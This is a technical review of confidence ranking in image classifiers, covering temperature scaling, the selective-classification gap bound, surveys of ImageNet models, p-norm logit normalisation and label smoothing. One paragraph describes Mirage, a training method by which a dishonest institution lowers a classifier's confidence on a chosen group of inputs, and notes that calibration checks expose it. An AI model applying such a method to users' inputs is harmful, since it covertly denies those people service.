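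*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which changing the temperature T changes the confidence ranking of three images. They rank A, B, C at T = 1, but B, A, C at T = 0.3 and A, C, B at T = 3. Image B, whose three losing classes are equally likely, drops from first place to last as the temperature rises.

As Cattelan and Silva note, temperature scaling does not change how the maximum logit or the logit margin ranks images, because it divides both by the same T for every image. It also leaves every predicted class unchanged. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that does so. Any more flexible linear method, such as matrix scaling, will change the predicted class for some possible logits, which may change the accuracy.

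### The order at very low and very high temperatures

As T approaches zero, the smallest gap dominates the sum. That gap is the logit margin, m, and factoring it out gives

$$S(T) = e^{-m/T}\Bigl(1 + \sum_{\text{other classes}} e^{-(d_j - m)/T}\Bigr)$$

The bracket lies between 1 and K − 1, where K is the number of classes. Taking logarithms shows that if two images' logit margins differ by more than T log(K − 1), the image with the larger margin must have the higher MSP. This threshold shrinks with T, so as T approaches 0, ranking by MSP becomes ranking by logit margin. Cattelan and Silva derive the same limit and use it to explain why a temperature below 1 can improve a ranking.

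At high temperatures every $d_j/T$ is small, and a series expansion gives

$$S(T) \approx (K-1) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_j d_j + \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_j d_j^2$$

The first term is the same for every image, so the sum of the gaps determines the order at high T. That sum equals K times the difference between the largest logit and the mean of all K logits, so images rank by this difference.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) relies on this limit to detect images unlike the training data. One part of its expansion measures the top logit's lead over the rest, and another measures the spread among the rest. A large T suppresses the second. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adds that calibration uses much milder temperatures, so a calibrated classifier would normally fall between the two limits.

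The cat and dog photographs from the first section show both limits. The cat's gaps are 2 and 3, and the dog's are 2.2 and 2.2. The dog has the larger margin, but the cat has the larger total gap, 5 against 4.4. The dog ranks higher below T ≈ 0.305 and the cat ranks higher above it, so raising T from 1 to reduce overconfidence would not change their order.

At very low T almost every MSP is close to 1, and at very high T every MSP is close to 1/K. The images still have a definite order in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a computer can create ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to an S(T) below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ gives exactly 1, so every image whose margin is well over 17 times T gets the same MSP of 1. Ranking by S(T) or its logarithm avoids most of these ties.

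### How many pairs swap?

Temperature scaling changes the order of two inputs if their curves, S₁(T) and S₂(T), cross an odd number of times between T = 1 and the fitted temperature. Rabanser and Papernot accept that the order can change, but argue in an appendix that this matters only for a "vanishingly small subset of inputs", because two curves meet only at isolated temperatures, and only when the logits are finely tuned. They are right that the temperatures are isolated, since two different curves of this kind can't coincide over a whole range. But their conclusion doesn't follow, because two inputs can change order without being tied at the fitted temperature.

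In their own example, every temperature above 1.72 reverses the order of the two images. The reversal does not depend on the exact logit values. If each of the six logits moves up or down by as much as 0.05, in any combination, the first image is still ahead at T = 1 and the second is still ahead at T = 3.

With three classes, two images swap order at some temperature exactly when one has the larger margin and the other has the larger lead over the mean. This follows because their confidence curves cross at most once, by a version of Descartes' rule of signs for sums of exponentials. How often pairs swap depends on the classifier. As a toy model, suppose that the margin and the gap from the second class to the third are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. Then one pair in six swaps somewhere between the two temperature extremes. A realistic temperature range would include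 only some of these swaps, but their share would not be negligible.

If the margins of a pair differ by more than T log(K − 1), the threshold from the low-temperature limit, the pair keeps its order at T and at every lower temperature. The threshold rises with the number of classes, so pairs with larger margin differences can swap. At T = 1.5, it is about 1.0 for three classes and 10.4 for a thousand.

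When there are many unlikely classes, a small change in the temperature T can change how images rank by MSP. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives all 999 losing classes logits 8 below the winner's for one photograph. For another, one losing class has a logit 1.5 below the winner's, and the rest are so low that they add almost nothing. At T = 1 the MSPs are 0.75 and 0.82, but at T = 0.9 they are 0.88 and 0.84, so the order reverses. Each losing class in the first photograph has a tiny probability, but together they hold 25% of the total at T = 1 and 12% at T = 0.9.

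We still can't tell from the number of swaps how much the ranking improves. Swapping two correct predictions, or two wrong ones, doesn't change the risk-coverage curve. A swap between a correct and a wrong prediction may make the ranking worse, because the usual fitting procedure chooses T to maximize the likelihood of the true labels, without regard to the order of images. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) suggests that calibration should tend to improve the order across images. Its evidence is that calibrated networks needed smaller sets of candidate labels, which doesn't directly test whether they catch more errors.

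The measured gain from choosing T to improve the ranking ranges from none to large. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, Cattelan and Silva cut NAURC from 0.44 to 0.20 this way, close to the logit margin's 0.19 on that network. A change to only a vanishing fraction of inputs couldn't produce a gain that large. On VGG16, an older network, the same procedure made no difference. Rabanser and Papernot may be right that the gain is usually small, but that has to be shown by measuring particular networks, and their argument about crossing curves doesn't establish it. The main text of their paper is more cautious than the appendix and reports small measured improvements.

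The temperature T that best calibrates a network's probabilities may be the wrong one for ranking its predictions. Calibrating an overconfident network requires T above 1, which makes the ranking depend less on the margin between the top two logits and more on the top logit's lead over the mean logit. Cattelan and Silva found that the best T for selective prediction was generally between 0 and 1.

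### The gap to a perfect ranking

Even the best order of images may fall well short of the perfect order used in excess AURC. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall at coverage c the selective-classification gap. If a is the accuracy on all images,

$$\Delta(c) = \overline{\text{acc}}(a, c) - \text{acc}(c), \qquad \overline{\text{acc}}(a, c) = \min(1,\, a/c)$$

where acc(c) is the accuracy among accepted predictions. The perfect order achieves 100% accuracy until it runs out of correct predictions, and then has to accept the errors.

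Their 2025 paper bounds this gap by a sum of terms, each meant to represent a different cause of the gap. The formulas assume two classes, 0 and 1. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that image x belongs to class 1, and $\eta_h(x)$ the probability that the classifier's label for x is right. $A_c$ is the set of images the system accepts at coverage c, and $A_c^*$ is a set of the same size made up of the images with the highest $\eta_h$.

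| Source of the gap | Term in the bound |
|---|---|
| Label noise: even the best possible label may be wrong | $1 - \max(\eta, 1-\eta)$, averaged over $A_c$ |
| Model limits: the classifier can't represent the best rule | $\lvert\eta_h - \eta\rvert$, averaged over $A_c$ |
| Ranking error: the score accepts the wrong images | average $\eta_h$ over $A_c^*$ minus average $\eta_h$ over $A_c$ |
| Sampling: the test set has only n images | $C\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ |
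| Optimisation and shift: training stops short of the best fit, or the images in use differ from those in training | an extra allowance |

C is an unspecified constant, and the bound is supposed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem covers the first four rows and assumes that the test images are drawn independently from one source. Rabanser and Papernot add the last row afterwards to allow for conditions outside the theorem, and they also include rounding ties and errors in setting the cut-off in that row.

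The table is a useful list of causes, but its terms can add up to more than the actual gap. For the 300 images from earlier in this section, suppose there are two classes and the classifier always predicts class 1, which is the more likely class for every image. At a coverage of two thirds, the perfect order gives 100% accuracy, an order by true chance of being correct gives 85%, and the calibrated score gives 80%. The gap of 20 points splits exactly into 15 points that no score based on the image could remove and 5 points of ranking error. The bound gives 20 points for label noise, 0 for model limits and 5 for ranking error, a total of 25, because it counts the hard images twice, as noisy and as wrongly accepted.

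More seriously, the model-limits term as printed can make the bound false. Suppose every image has a 40% chance of belonging to class 1, and the classifier always predicts class 1. Its accuracy is 40%, so at any coverage up to 40% the gap is 60 points. Label noise contributes 40 points to the bound. The ranking error is zero because all images are alike, and the model-limits term is zero because $\eta_h$ equals η whenever the prediction is class 1. The upper bound is therefore 40 points, which is less than the actual gap.

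A natural repair replaces $|\eta_h - \eta|$ with $\max(\eta, 1-\eta) - \eta_h$, the amount by which the classifier's label is less likely to be right than the best label. That gives the missing 20 points here. But label noise and model limits then always add up to the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap, so the bound would hold without any ranking term. An exact split has only two parts:

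$$\Delta(c) = \bigl(\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c) - E[\eta_h \mid A_c^*]\bigr) + \bigl(E[\eta_h \mid A_c^*] - E[\eta_h \mid A_c]\bigr)$$

This appears as an intermediate step in Rabanser and Papernot's proof. The first bracket is what remains after ordering images by their true chance of being classified correctly, and the second is the ranking error, which is the only part a better confidence score can reduce.

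The same formulas show that a strictly increasing calibration map changes neither the model-limits term nor the ranking error in the gap. Both terms depend only on the predicted labels, the true probabilities and the set of accepted images, and the map changes none of these. Rabanser and Papernot write that the map leaves the ranking error alone but reduces the model-limits term, and this reduction does not follow from the formulas.

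The sampling term understates the sampling error at low coverage because it depends on the total number of test images, n, while selective accuracy uses only the accepted images. With 10,000 test images and 1% coverage, only 100 predictions count, so the standard error is ten times what it would be for the same accuracy on all 10,000.

Measuring the ranking error itself is hard, because a test set normally has one label per image, which doesn't show the true chance that a prediction is right. Rabanser and Papernot suggest an indirect test based on work by Gollakota and colleagues. It compares the squared error of the classifier's confidence with that of a second model trained to predict the classifier's errors from the image or the network's internal features. The confidence should be calibrated first, because otherwise the second model could have a lower error just by correcting the probabilities.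 If the second model's error is still lower after calibration, the confidence score is missing information that could improve the ranking.

Rabanser and Papernot also claim that the ranking error is at most the square root of twice the best possible improvement in squared error. But they divide by the coverage in one line of the proof and omit the division in the next, so at 10% coverage their argument supports at best a bound ten times as large.

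## Surveys of trained image classifiers

Two groups have used publicly available pretrained classifiers to measure how much a poor choice of confidence score or temperature worsens ranking. In 2023, Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers, nearly always with MSP as the confidence score. Cattelan and Silva, in a study first posted in 2023 and published in 2024, compared different scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers.

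### Which of 523 models rank their errors best

Galil and colleagues downloaded their models from Torchvision and Timm, two public libraries of trained networks. The median failure AUROC was 0.85. Scores ranged from 0.77 for EfficientNet-V2-XL, the convolutional network whose accepted predictions never exceed 95% accuracy, to 0.88 for ViT-L/16-384, a large vision transformer. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence.

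One ViT reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage. At that coverage, it would label about 23,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and get about 235 of those wrong. The same model could label 80% of the images at 95% accuracy. Models outside the ViT family, including those with similar overall accuracy, covered at most 30% of the images at 99% accuracy.

*Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), an earlier version of the survey with 484 models, called ViT "by far the most superior architecture" for this purpose. The 2023 version limits the claim to ViTs trained with certain recipes; other ViTs did not stand out.

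Extra training data doesn't explain the gap either. Plex L, a large modified ViT designed partly for reliable uncertainty, was trained on 4 billion images. Its failure AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.885 for the smaller ViT-L/16-384. Eighteen ViTs in the survey beat Plex L, including two with only 22 and 36 million parameters. Some ViTs with no pretraining on a larger dataset also ranked their predictions very well. In eight pairs of ViTs that differed only in this pretraining, it raised failure AUROC by just 0.16 percentage points.

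### Calibration is an unreliable guide to ranking

Across all 523 models, the rank correlation between failure AUROC and ECE was −0.44. Lower ECE is better, so models that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other, but the relationship was loose. For the 484 models of 2022, the correlation was −0.5.

Within a single family of models, the correlation can be much stronger or have the opposite sign. It was −0.74 among 33 ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. Among 28 XCiTs, a variant of the image transformer, it was +0.76, so the best-calibrated XCiT would tend to be one of the worst at ranking.

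Model size has equally mixed effects. The sign of each number in this table shows whether larger models in the family did better (positive) or worse (negative).

| Family | Models | Size and failure AUROC | Size and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (the strong group) | 31 | +0.50 | −0.67 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.79 | +0.94 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | +0.35 | +0.02 |
| NFNet | 13 | +0.63 | +0.81 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 15 | −0.63 | −0.47 |

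Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that ECE grew with network depth and width. Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECE and either parameter count or accuracy across the whole survey. Both results can be right, because Guo and colleagues varied the size of one kind of network at a time, and the effect of size is often strong within a family.

Correlations for the smaller families are less reliable. Several families in the survey have only four models, and some of these show a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Four models in random order would produce one of these values one time in twelve, and the survey reports dozens of such correlations, so some of the perfect ones could be due to chance.

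### Distillation, temperature and dropout

To isolate the effect of a training method, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and otherwise identical training. They did this for adversarial training, pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, several kinds of training on partly labelled data, and knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher" network.

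Distillation helped most, for both failure AUROC and ECE. It almost always raised failure AUROC, even when the teacher was much worse than the student at ranking and calibration, so the benefit can't come simply from copying a good teacher's confidence. In one set of comparisons, the teacher was the original network and the student was a pruned copy, with some of its parts removed. These students tended to improve on only one of the two measures. Pruning without distillation improved neither, so the gain probably came from the distillation. The researchers don't know why distillation helps.

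They also applied temperature scaling to every model, fitting T for likelihood on 5,000 randomly chosen images, five from each class, and testing on the other 45,000. They report that it "consistently and greatly" improves failure AUROC, which overstates their results. Models with a fitted T above 1 tended to lose failure AUROC, and the gains came mostly from models with T below 1. This would be expected mathematically, because a lower temperature makes MSP depend more on the closest rival class.

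A fitted T below 1 means the likelihood improves when the softmax becomes more confident. So the average benefit of temperature scaling for ranking depends on how many networks in the collection are underconfident. On a collection of overconfident networks, such as those Guo and colleagues studied, it might leave the ranking no better or make it slightly worse.

Temperature scaling did not always reduce ECE, because it minimises the negative log-likelihood, and a temperature that lowers this may not lower ECE. It brought the worst models close to the middling ones, but the strong ViTs still performed better.

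Monte Carlo dropout lowered failure AUROC in all 11 networks on which Galil and colleagues tried it, by between 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points. This extends the comparison by Geifman and El-Yaniv to more architectures, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dropout, because the dropout version used entropy as its confidence score while the ordinary version used MSP. On VGG16, the loss was 1.7 points. Cattelan and Silva found that replacing MSP with entropy on VGG16, without dropout, lowers failure AUROC by about 1.05 points. More than half of the loss on that network may therefore be due to the switch to entropy.

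### How p-norm normalisation works

Galil and colleagues showed that some very accurate networks rank their own predictions poorly. Cattelan and Silva then asked whether a different formula could recover a better ranking from these networks' logits. They compared six logit-based scores, including MSP and the logit margin, with and without adjustments to the logits.

The adjustment that worked best is p-norm normalisation, followed by taking the largest logit. It has three steps.

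1. Subtract the mean of all the logits, μ, from each logit.
2. Compute the p-norm of the result, which means raising the absolute value of each centred logit to the power p, adding them up, and taking the p-th root of the sum.
3. Divide the largest centred logit by this norm.

As a formula, with $z_{\max}$ for the largest logit, the score is

$$\frac{z_{\max} - \mu}{\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} |z_k - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

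The cat photograph has logits of 4, 2 and 1, with a mean of 2.33. The centred logits are 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. With p = 5, their norm is 1.76, so the score is 1.67/1.76, or 0.94. It can't exceed 1, but it isn't a probability. Temperature doesn't change the score, because dividing all the logits by T divides both the numerator and the denominator by T.

The purpose is clearer with a thousand classes, as in the two ImageNet photographs from the discussion of temperature. In photograph A, the other 999 classes all have logits 8 below that of the top class. In photograph B, one class has a logit only 1.5 below the top, and here the other 998 are 20 below.

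| | MSP at T = 1 | Normalised maximum logit, p = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A: no close rival | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Photograph B: one close rival | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranks B above A because A's 999 unlikely classes together have a quarter of the probability. After centring, their logits are all about −0.008, and the fifth powers are too small to affect A's score. The second-highest class in B still has a centred logit of 18.5, against 20.0 for the highest, so it lowers B's score. A larger p gives the largest logits more influence.

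A low temperature does something similar. Cattelan and Silva show that

$$\text{MSP}_T = \left(\frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\lVert e^{\mathbf{z}} \rVert_{1/T}}\right)^{1/T}$$

where the double bars denote the p-norm with p = 1/T. MSP with temperature scaling is thus a p-norm score without the centring, applied to the exponentials of the logits. The exponentials are the drawback, because the exponential of a logit near zero is about 1, and hundreds of these can add up. On a network called EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and below together had twice the influence of the runner-up on ordinary MSP. Choosing T to suit the ranking cut this from 2.02 times the runner-up's influence to 0.005, and the normalised maximum logit cut it to 0.024. Cattelan and Silva warn that a very low T can also suppress some of the larger logits, which may carry useful information.

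Centring removes any constant added to all of an image's logits, so the method also works on the logarithms of softmax values when a service doesn't provide logits.

With only a few classes, the normalised score can fall when it should rise, because the formula uses absolute values. If the cat photograph's fox logit fell from 1 to −2, the probability assigned to fox would fall and MSP would rise from 0.84 to 0.88. But the normalised score would fall from 0.94 to 0.76, because the fox's centred logit would now be a large negative number. With a thousand classes, most centred logits are close to zero, so this matters much less. Apart from ImageNet, Cattelan and Silva tested the method on one network for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and one for breeds of cats and dogs. It improved the risk-coverage curve for both, but these results don't show how well it would work with three classes.

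### Two networks that respond differently

Cattelan and Silva split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing. On the tuning images, they tried values of T from 0.01 to 3 and whole-number values of p up to 10, and kept whichever gave the lowest AURC. They also fitted T the usual way, by maximizing likelihood. They averaged all results over ten random splits.

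The table gives the NAURC of seven scores on two networks. Lower is better.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, T fitted for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, T fitted for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Negative entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Maximum logit after p-norm normalisation | 0.169 | 0.202 |

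EfficientNet-V2-XL labels about 86% of the test images correctly and VGG16 about 72%, but VGG16 has by far the better ranking with maximum softmax probability (MSP). Fitting the temperature T for likelihood removes only a third as much of the excess as the best method does. The plain maximum logit is the worst score for EfficientNet-V2-XL, but normalisation makes it the best. The network can then reach 98% accuracy at 55% coverage, whereas with MSP it couldn't reach that accuracy at any coverage.

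On VGG16, no score tested beats the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and both the margin and the normalised maximum logit rank the model's predictions worse than MSP does. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend checking any new score on the tuning images and going back to MSP if there is no gain.

They found a worthwhile improvement, meaning more than 0.01 in NAURC, for 58 of the 84 models. The normalised maximum logit lowered NAURC by an average of 0.069 over all 84 models, with anything smaller than that threshold counted as zero. The plain logit margin, which needs no tuning, lowered it by 0.055. Setting p to 5 for every model gave a reduction of 0.068, almost as much as tuning p. These averages assume that people can tell from held-out images when to keep MSP, so even the untuned scores need some labelled data.

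These methods need little tuning data. When the tuning set was cut from 5,000 images to 500, or one for every two classes, the average gain from the normalised maximum logit fell only from 0.069 to 0.067, and the gain from fitting T for AURC fell from 0.058 to 0.052. The gains also largely carried over to a newly collected ImageNet test set.

After tuning, AURC followed accuracy almost perfectly across the 84 models. This is partly because a model with fewer errors has a lower AURC at any given quality of ranking. But coverage at a required accuracy showed the same pattern, and NAURC tended to be better in more accurate models. The apparent trade-off between accuracy and ranking, in which the confidence scores of some of the most accurate networks separated correct from incorrect predictions poorly, came mostly from using MSP.

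The 84 models include three of the strong ViTs, and no adjustment improved the NAURC of any of them by as much as 0.01. Torchvision's own ViTs, whose training recipe was not among the successful ones, did improve. For example, Torchvision's ViT-L/16 and a strong ViT called ViT-B/16-SAM are both about 80% accurate. Their NAURCs are 0.225 and 0.157 with MSP, and 0.166 and 0.156 with the best score for each. On this evidence, much of the advantage that puzzled Galil and colleagues comes from how well MSP suits the strong ViTs' logits. The weaker ViT's logits also allow a ranking that is nearly as good, but MSP does not produce it.

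### Is underconfidence to blame?

Cattelan and Silva initially expected the opposite, that unusually large logits would mark images on which a network was overconfident and likely to be wrong. Normalising the logits would then rank the network's mistakes lower in confidence.

Their results contradicted this. Networks that gave many predictions an MSP above 0.999 usually ranked their predictions well already. The networks with room for improvement were less confident. Cattelan and Silva plotted the calibration of two of these, EfficientNet-V2-XL and WideResNet50-2, and both were right more often than their MSP implied. They conclude that overconfidence does not necessarily harm the ranking, but underconfidence may. They suggest that an underconfident network can give too much probability to its least likely classes, as with photograph A.

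The 523-model survey fits this account, since the gains in ranking there came mostly from networks with a fitted T below 1.

Still, low confidence alone doesn't make a ranking worse, since halving every MSP would keep the order. Even a large share of probability on implausible classes would do no harm if their total probability relative to the top class were the same for every image, because the order would then still depend on the strongest competing classes. The ranking gets worse when this relative probability varies between images for reasons that have little to do with whether the predicted label is right. Underconfidence is a useful sign that this may be happening, because a fitted T below 1 is easy to check.

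The same study shows how poorly ECE tracks the gain in ranking.

| Confidence score | Mean ECE | Average reduction in NAURC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 13.1% | 0 |
| MSP, T fitted for likelihood | 3.0% | 0.037 |
| MSP, T fitted for AURC | 10.4% | 0.058 |
| MSP of p-norm normalised logits, tuned for AURC | 10.8% | 0.068 |

Ordinary temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error and produced a little over half of the best average improvement in ranking. Tuning for ranking instead left most of the calibration error in place, and some networks went from underconfident to overconfident even as their ranking improved.

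### Clues about training recipes

Architecture and size probably don't fully explain why some networks are underconfident in this way. The 84 models include MNASNet, a small network for mobile phones, in four widths.

| MNASNet width | NAURC with MSP | NAURC with the better of MSP and the normalised maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.201 |
| 0.75 | 0.306 | 0.197 |
| 1.0 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
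| 1.3 | 0.327 | 0.183 |

As the network widens, the ranking with MSP gets worse, then better, then much worse, while the ranking with the better score improves steadily and then levels off. Differences in training could explain the jumps with MSP. Some older designs (AlexNet, all eight VGG networks and both SqueezeNets) did best with MSP, while every EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and Swin model improved with another score.

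Cattelan and Silva suspect modern training techniques that use "soft" labels, which divide the target probability among several classes. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the true class to all the others, and mixup blends two images and their labels.

A table by Galil and colleagues gives this idea mixed support. It compares seven ViT training recipes, three of which produced the strong rankings. After examining the settings, they found that only the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update, might still explain the gap. It was 4,096 in the three successful recipes and at most 2,048 in the other four, but they doubted that this difference could explain so large a gap.

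But two other settings in the table separate the successful recipes from the unsuccessful ones equally well. Only the three successful recipes used dropout during training, and only the four unsuccessful ones used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes the labels to match. Galil and colleagues set aside such augmentations (artificial changes to the training images) because two of the three successful recipes did without the advanced ones. That shows a network can rank well without them, but not that they are harmless.

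CutMix produces soft labels, so its place in the table fits the suspicion that soft labels harm the ranking. Label smoothing doesn't fit, because all three successful recipes used it and one of the unsuccessful ones did not. Distillation also trains a network on soft labels, and it improved the ranking more than any other training method in the survey. A teacher's probabilities differ from image to image and may carry information about which images are hard, while label smoothing softens every label in the same way. If soft labels are to blame, the harm may depend on what the labels contain.

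A survey of existing models can't settle this. The seven recipes differ in about twenty settings, so many explanations fit, and the effects of batch size, dropout and CutMix can't be separated when all three always change together. The matched pairs for distillation are better evidence, but they cover only combinations that someone had already trained and published. The ten random splits measure how much the results depend on the choice of test images, but not how much a network's ranking would change if it were retrained from scratch.

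The second study is not an independent replication, because Cattelan and Silva deliberately included models that Galil and colleagues had highlighted, and both groups tested on the same ImageNet validation images. The proportion of 58 in 84 comes from two software libraries whose contributors mostly compete on accuracy. The models that either group names date from 2022 or earlier, and training recipes have changed since, so the proportion could be quite different for classifiers trained in 2025 or 2026. To find out which ingredient of a recipe harms the confidence estimates, researchers have to train the same network repeatedly and change one ingredient at a time.

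## Experiments that change the training or the confidence score

Label smoothing and mixup train a network on soft labels, and both tend to reduce overconfidence. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared networks trained with these and other calibration methods to the same networks trained normally. Most of the methods either did not improve the ranking of predictions by confidence or made it worse.

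The ordinary networks had plenty of room to improve. On CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2, a small network for phones, had an AURC of 0.0097 and an excess AURC of 0.0067, which imply an error rate of about 7.6%. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the correct predictions also accepted 46% of the wrong ones, or about 350 of 760 errors on a test set of 10,000 images.

### How label smoothing changes the logits

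With ordinary labels, the training target is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing of strength α changes these targets to 1 − α + α/K and α/K, where K is the number of classes. The training loss pushes each logit up or down in proportion to the difference between its target and its current softmax value. If the predicted label has a true chance q of being right, smoothing therefore adds an average downward push on the predicted class's logit of

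$$\alpha\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the extra downward push on the winning logit is 0.085 when q is 0.95 and 0.04 when q is 0.5, so smoothing lowers that logit most on the images the network is most likely to get right. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that smoothing worsened the rankings across several large tasks and architectures, and they attribute this to the uneven push.

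The imbalance wouldn't reorder the images if training were perfect, because a network that fitted the smoothed targets exactly would have an MSP of (1 − α)q + α/K, which still rises with q. But the differences between the most reliable predictions would become very small, as the table shows for 1,000 classes and α = 0.1. The "lead" is the logarithm of MSP/(1 − MSP), which measures how far the largest logit exceeds the others combined.

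| True chance of being right | Lead with ordinary labels | MSP with smoothing | Lead with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.450 | −0.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.810 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.891 | 2.10 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.899 | 2.19 |

The last two rows differ by 2.3 with ordinary labels but by only 0.09 with smoothing, so an error of 0.1 in a network's logits could easily reverse their order. If this explanation is right, smoothing should do the most harm at low coverage, where the system must choose among its most confident predictions.

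Xia and colleagues also found that normalising the logits after training, as the p-norm method does, recovers ranking performance lost to label smoothing. This may be why that method helped so many of the public ImageNet models. It's harder to explain why all three successful ViT recipes used smoothing, though something else in those recipes may have made up for the harm.

Mixup also softens the labels, by blending pairs of photographs and their labels. For a blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph, the loss is lowest when the softmax gives cat 0.7 and dog 0.3, a logit gap of only 0.85. Zhu and colleagues drew the proportions at random from a distribution in which one photograph makes up more than 90% of the blend about two thirds of the time. The proportions don't depend on how hard either photograph is to classify.

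Soft labels can be used deliberately to distort a confidence ranking. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), describes Mirage, a training method that a dishonest institution could use to lower a classifier's confidence on a chosen group of inputs. Mirage applies label smoothing with α = 1 − ε to that group only, so the target is ε + (1 − ε)/K for the true class and (1 − ε)/K for each other class. With ten classes and ε = 0.2, these targets are 0.28 and 0.08. The network can still label these inputs correctly, but a cut-off on MSP rejects them. A calibration check is useful here because the group's accuracy is far above its confidence.

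### Four confidence scores on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot compared four ways of producing a confidence score on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18, a WideResNet-50 and a small network with two convolutional layers. They trained each network for 200 passes through the data and averaged the results over five random seeds.

Two of the four scores, plain MSP and MSP after temperature scaling, come from the same trained network. The third comes from self-adaptive training, which uses the given labels for the first half of training. After that, each update sets the target to 90% of the old target plus 10% of the network's current prediction. If the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of 0.2, the target for that class falls from 1 to 0.48 after ten updates. The method also adds an "abstain" class.

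The fourth score comes from a deep ensemble of five networks that differ in their random starting weights. Averaging their outputs can change which images rank as more confident. Suppose all five networks give photograph A a probability of 0.80 for cat, while their probabilities for dog on photograph B are 0.90, 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.35. The first network alone ranks B above A, but the ensemble ranks A above B because its averages are 0.80 for A and 0.65 for B.

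Temperature scaling improved ECE on all three architectures but left excess AURC largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training improved both measures slightly, and the ensembles reduced excess AURC the most. For the small network, the ensemble had an excess AURC of 0.065 and an ECE of 1.9%.

The same pattern held on CIFAR-10 and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 kinds of car. On CIFAR-10, the temperature-scaled WideResNet-50 had an ECE of 2.2%, close to that of the small CIFAR-100 ensemble, but its excess AURC was only 0.003. So two classifiers can have nearly the same ECE even when one is much closer to a perfect ranking. These results don't show which method is better, because both the network and the dataset differ.

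The temperature comparison is the best controlled, because the network and its labels stay fixed. Its result also fits the survey of 523 models, where temperature scaling improved the ranking mainly in underconfident networks, since networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR are usually overconfident. Rabanser and Papernot fitted the temperature for calibration, so their experiment doesn't show how well a temperature chosen for ranking would have worked.

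The ensemble result is harder to interpret because an ensemble usually makes fewer errors than one network, and excess AURC depends on the error rate as well as the ranking. If the error rate fell from 40% to 30% while NAURC stayed at 0.2, excess AURC would still fall from 0.061 to 0.050. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge a similar problem with self-adaptive training and mixup, which change both accuracy and ranking. Reporting NAURC would have helped separate the two effects.

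Their experiments on network size have the same weakness. Larger networks came closer to a perfect order on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, but larger networks also tend to make fewer mistakes. In another test, they used versions of the CIFAR datasets that several people had relabelled and picked out the images on which the annotators disagreed most. Accuracy at a given coverage was lower on the more disputed images. A better confidence score can't remove the part of this shortfall that comes from the labels.

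### Can another network predict the mistakes?

Rabanser and Papernot also ran their indirect test of ranking error. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small second network to predict the ResNet-18's mistakes from its 512 internal features. The second network's advantage is how much lower its squared error is than that of the ResNet-18's confidence.

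On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage grew a lot during training for MSP and temperature scaling, but stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, it grew for every method except the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, it hardly changed for any method. Temperature scaling had corrected much of the miscalibration, so the remaining advantage suggests that the score had lost information.

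However, the plots show only how much the advantage has changed since the first pass through the data. The line would also be flat for a method whose confidence left out a lot of information at the start and just as much later. Rabanser and Papernot read a flat line as evidence of a nearly perfect ranking, but that conclusion also requires the starting values.

### Outputs trained for abstention

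Self-adaptive training, Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet are among the methods that train a network to reject images as well as label them. Deep Gamblers adds a logit for abstention, and SelectiveNet adds a separate output, called a selection head, that scores each image for acceptance. The obvious way to use such a network is to rank images by the added output.

Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, found that networks trained with a special output for selection often give better results when their predictions are ranked by the ordinary classification scores instead. They conclude that these training methods did well because they produce a classifier that generalises better, and that the special output contributes little.

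This experiment is useful because it separates the effect of the training from that of the score. A plausible reason for the result is that a large network eventually labels nearly all its training images correctly, so few mistakes remain for training the abstention output. Rabanser and Papernot avoided this problem by training their error predictor on held-out images.

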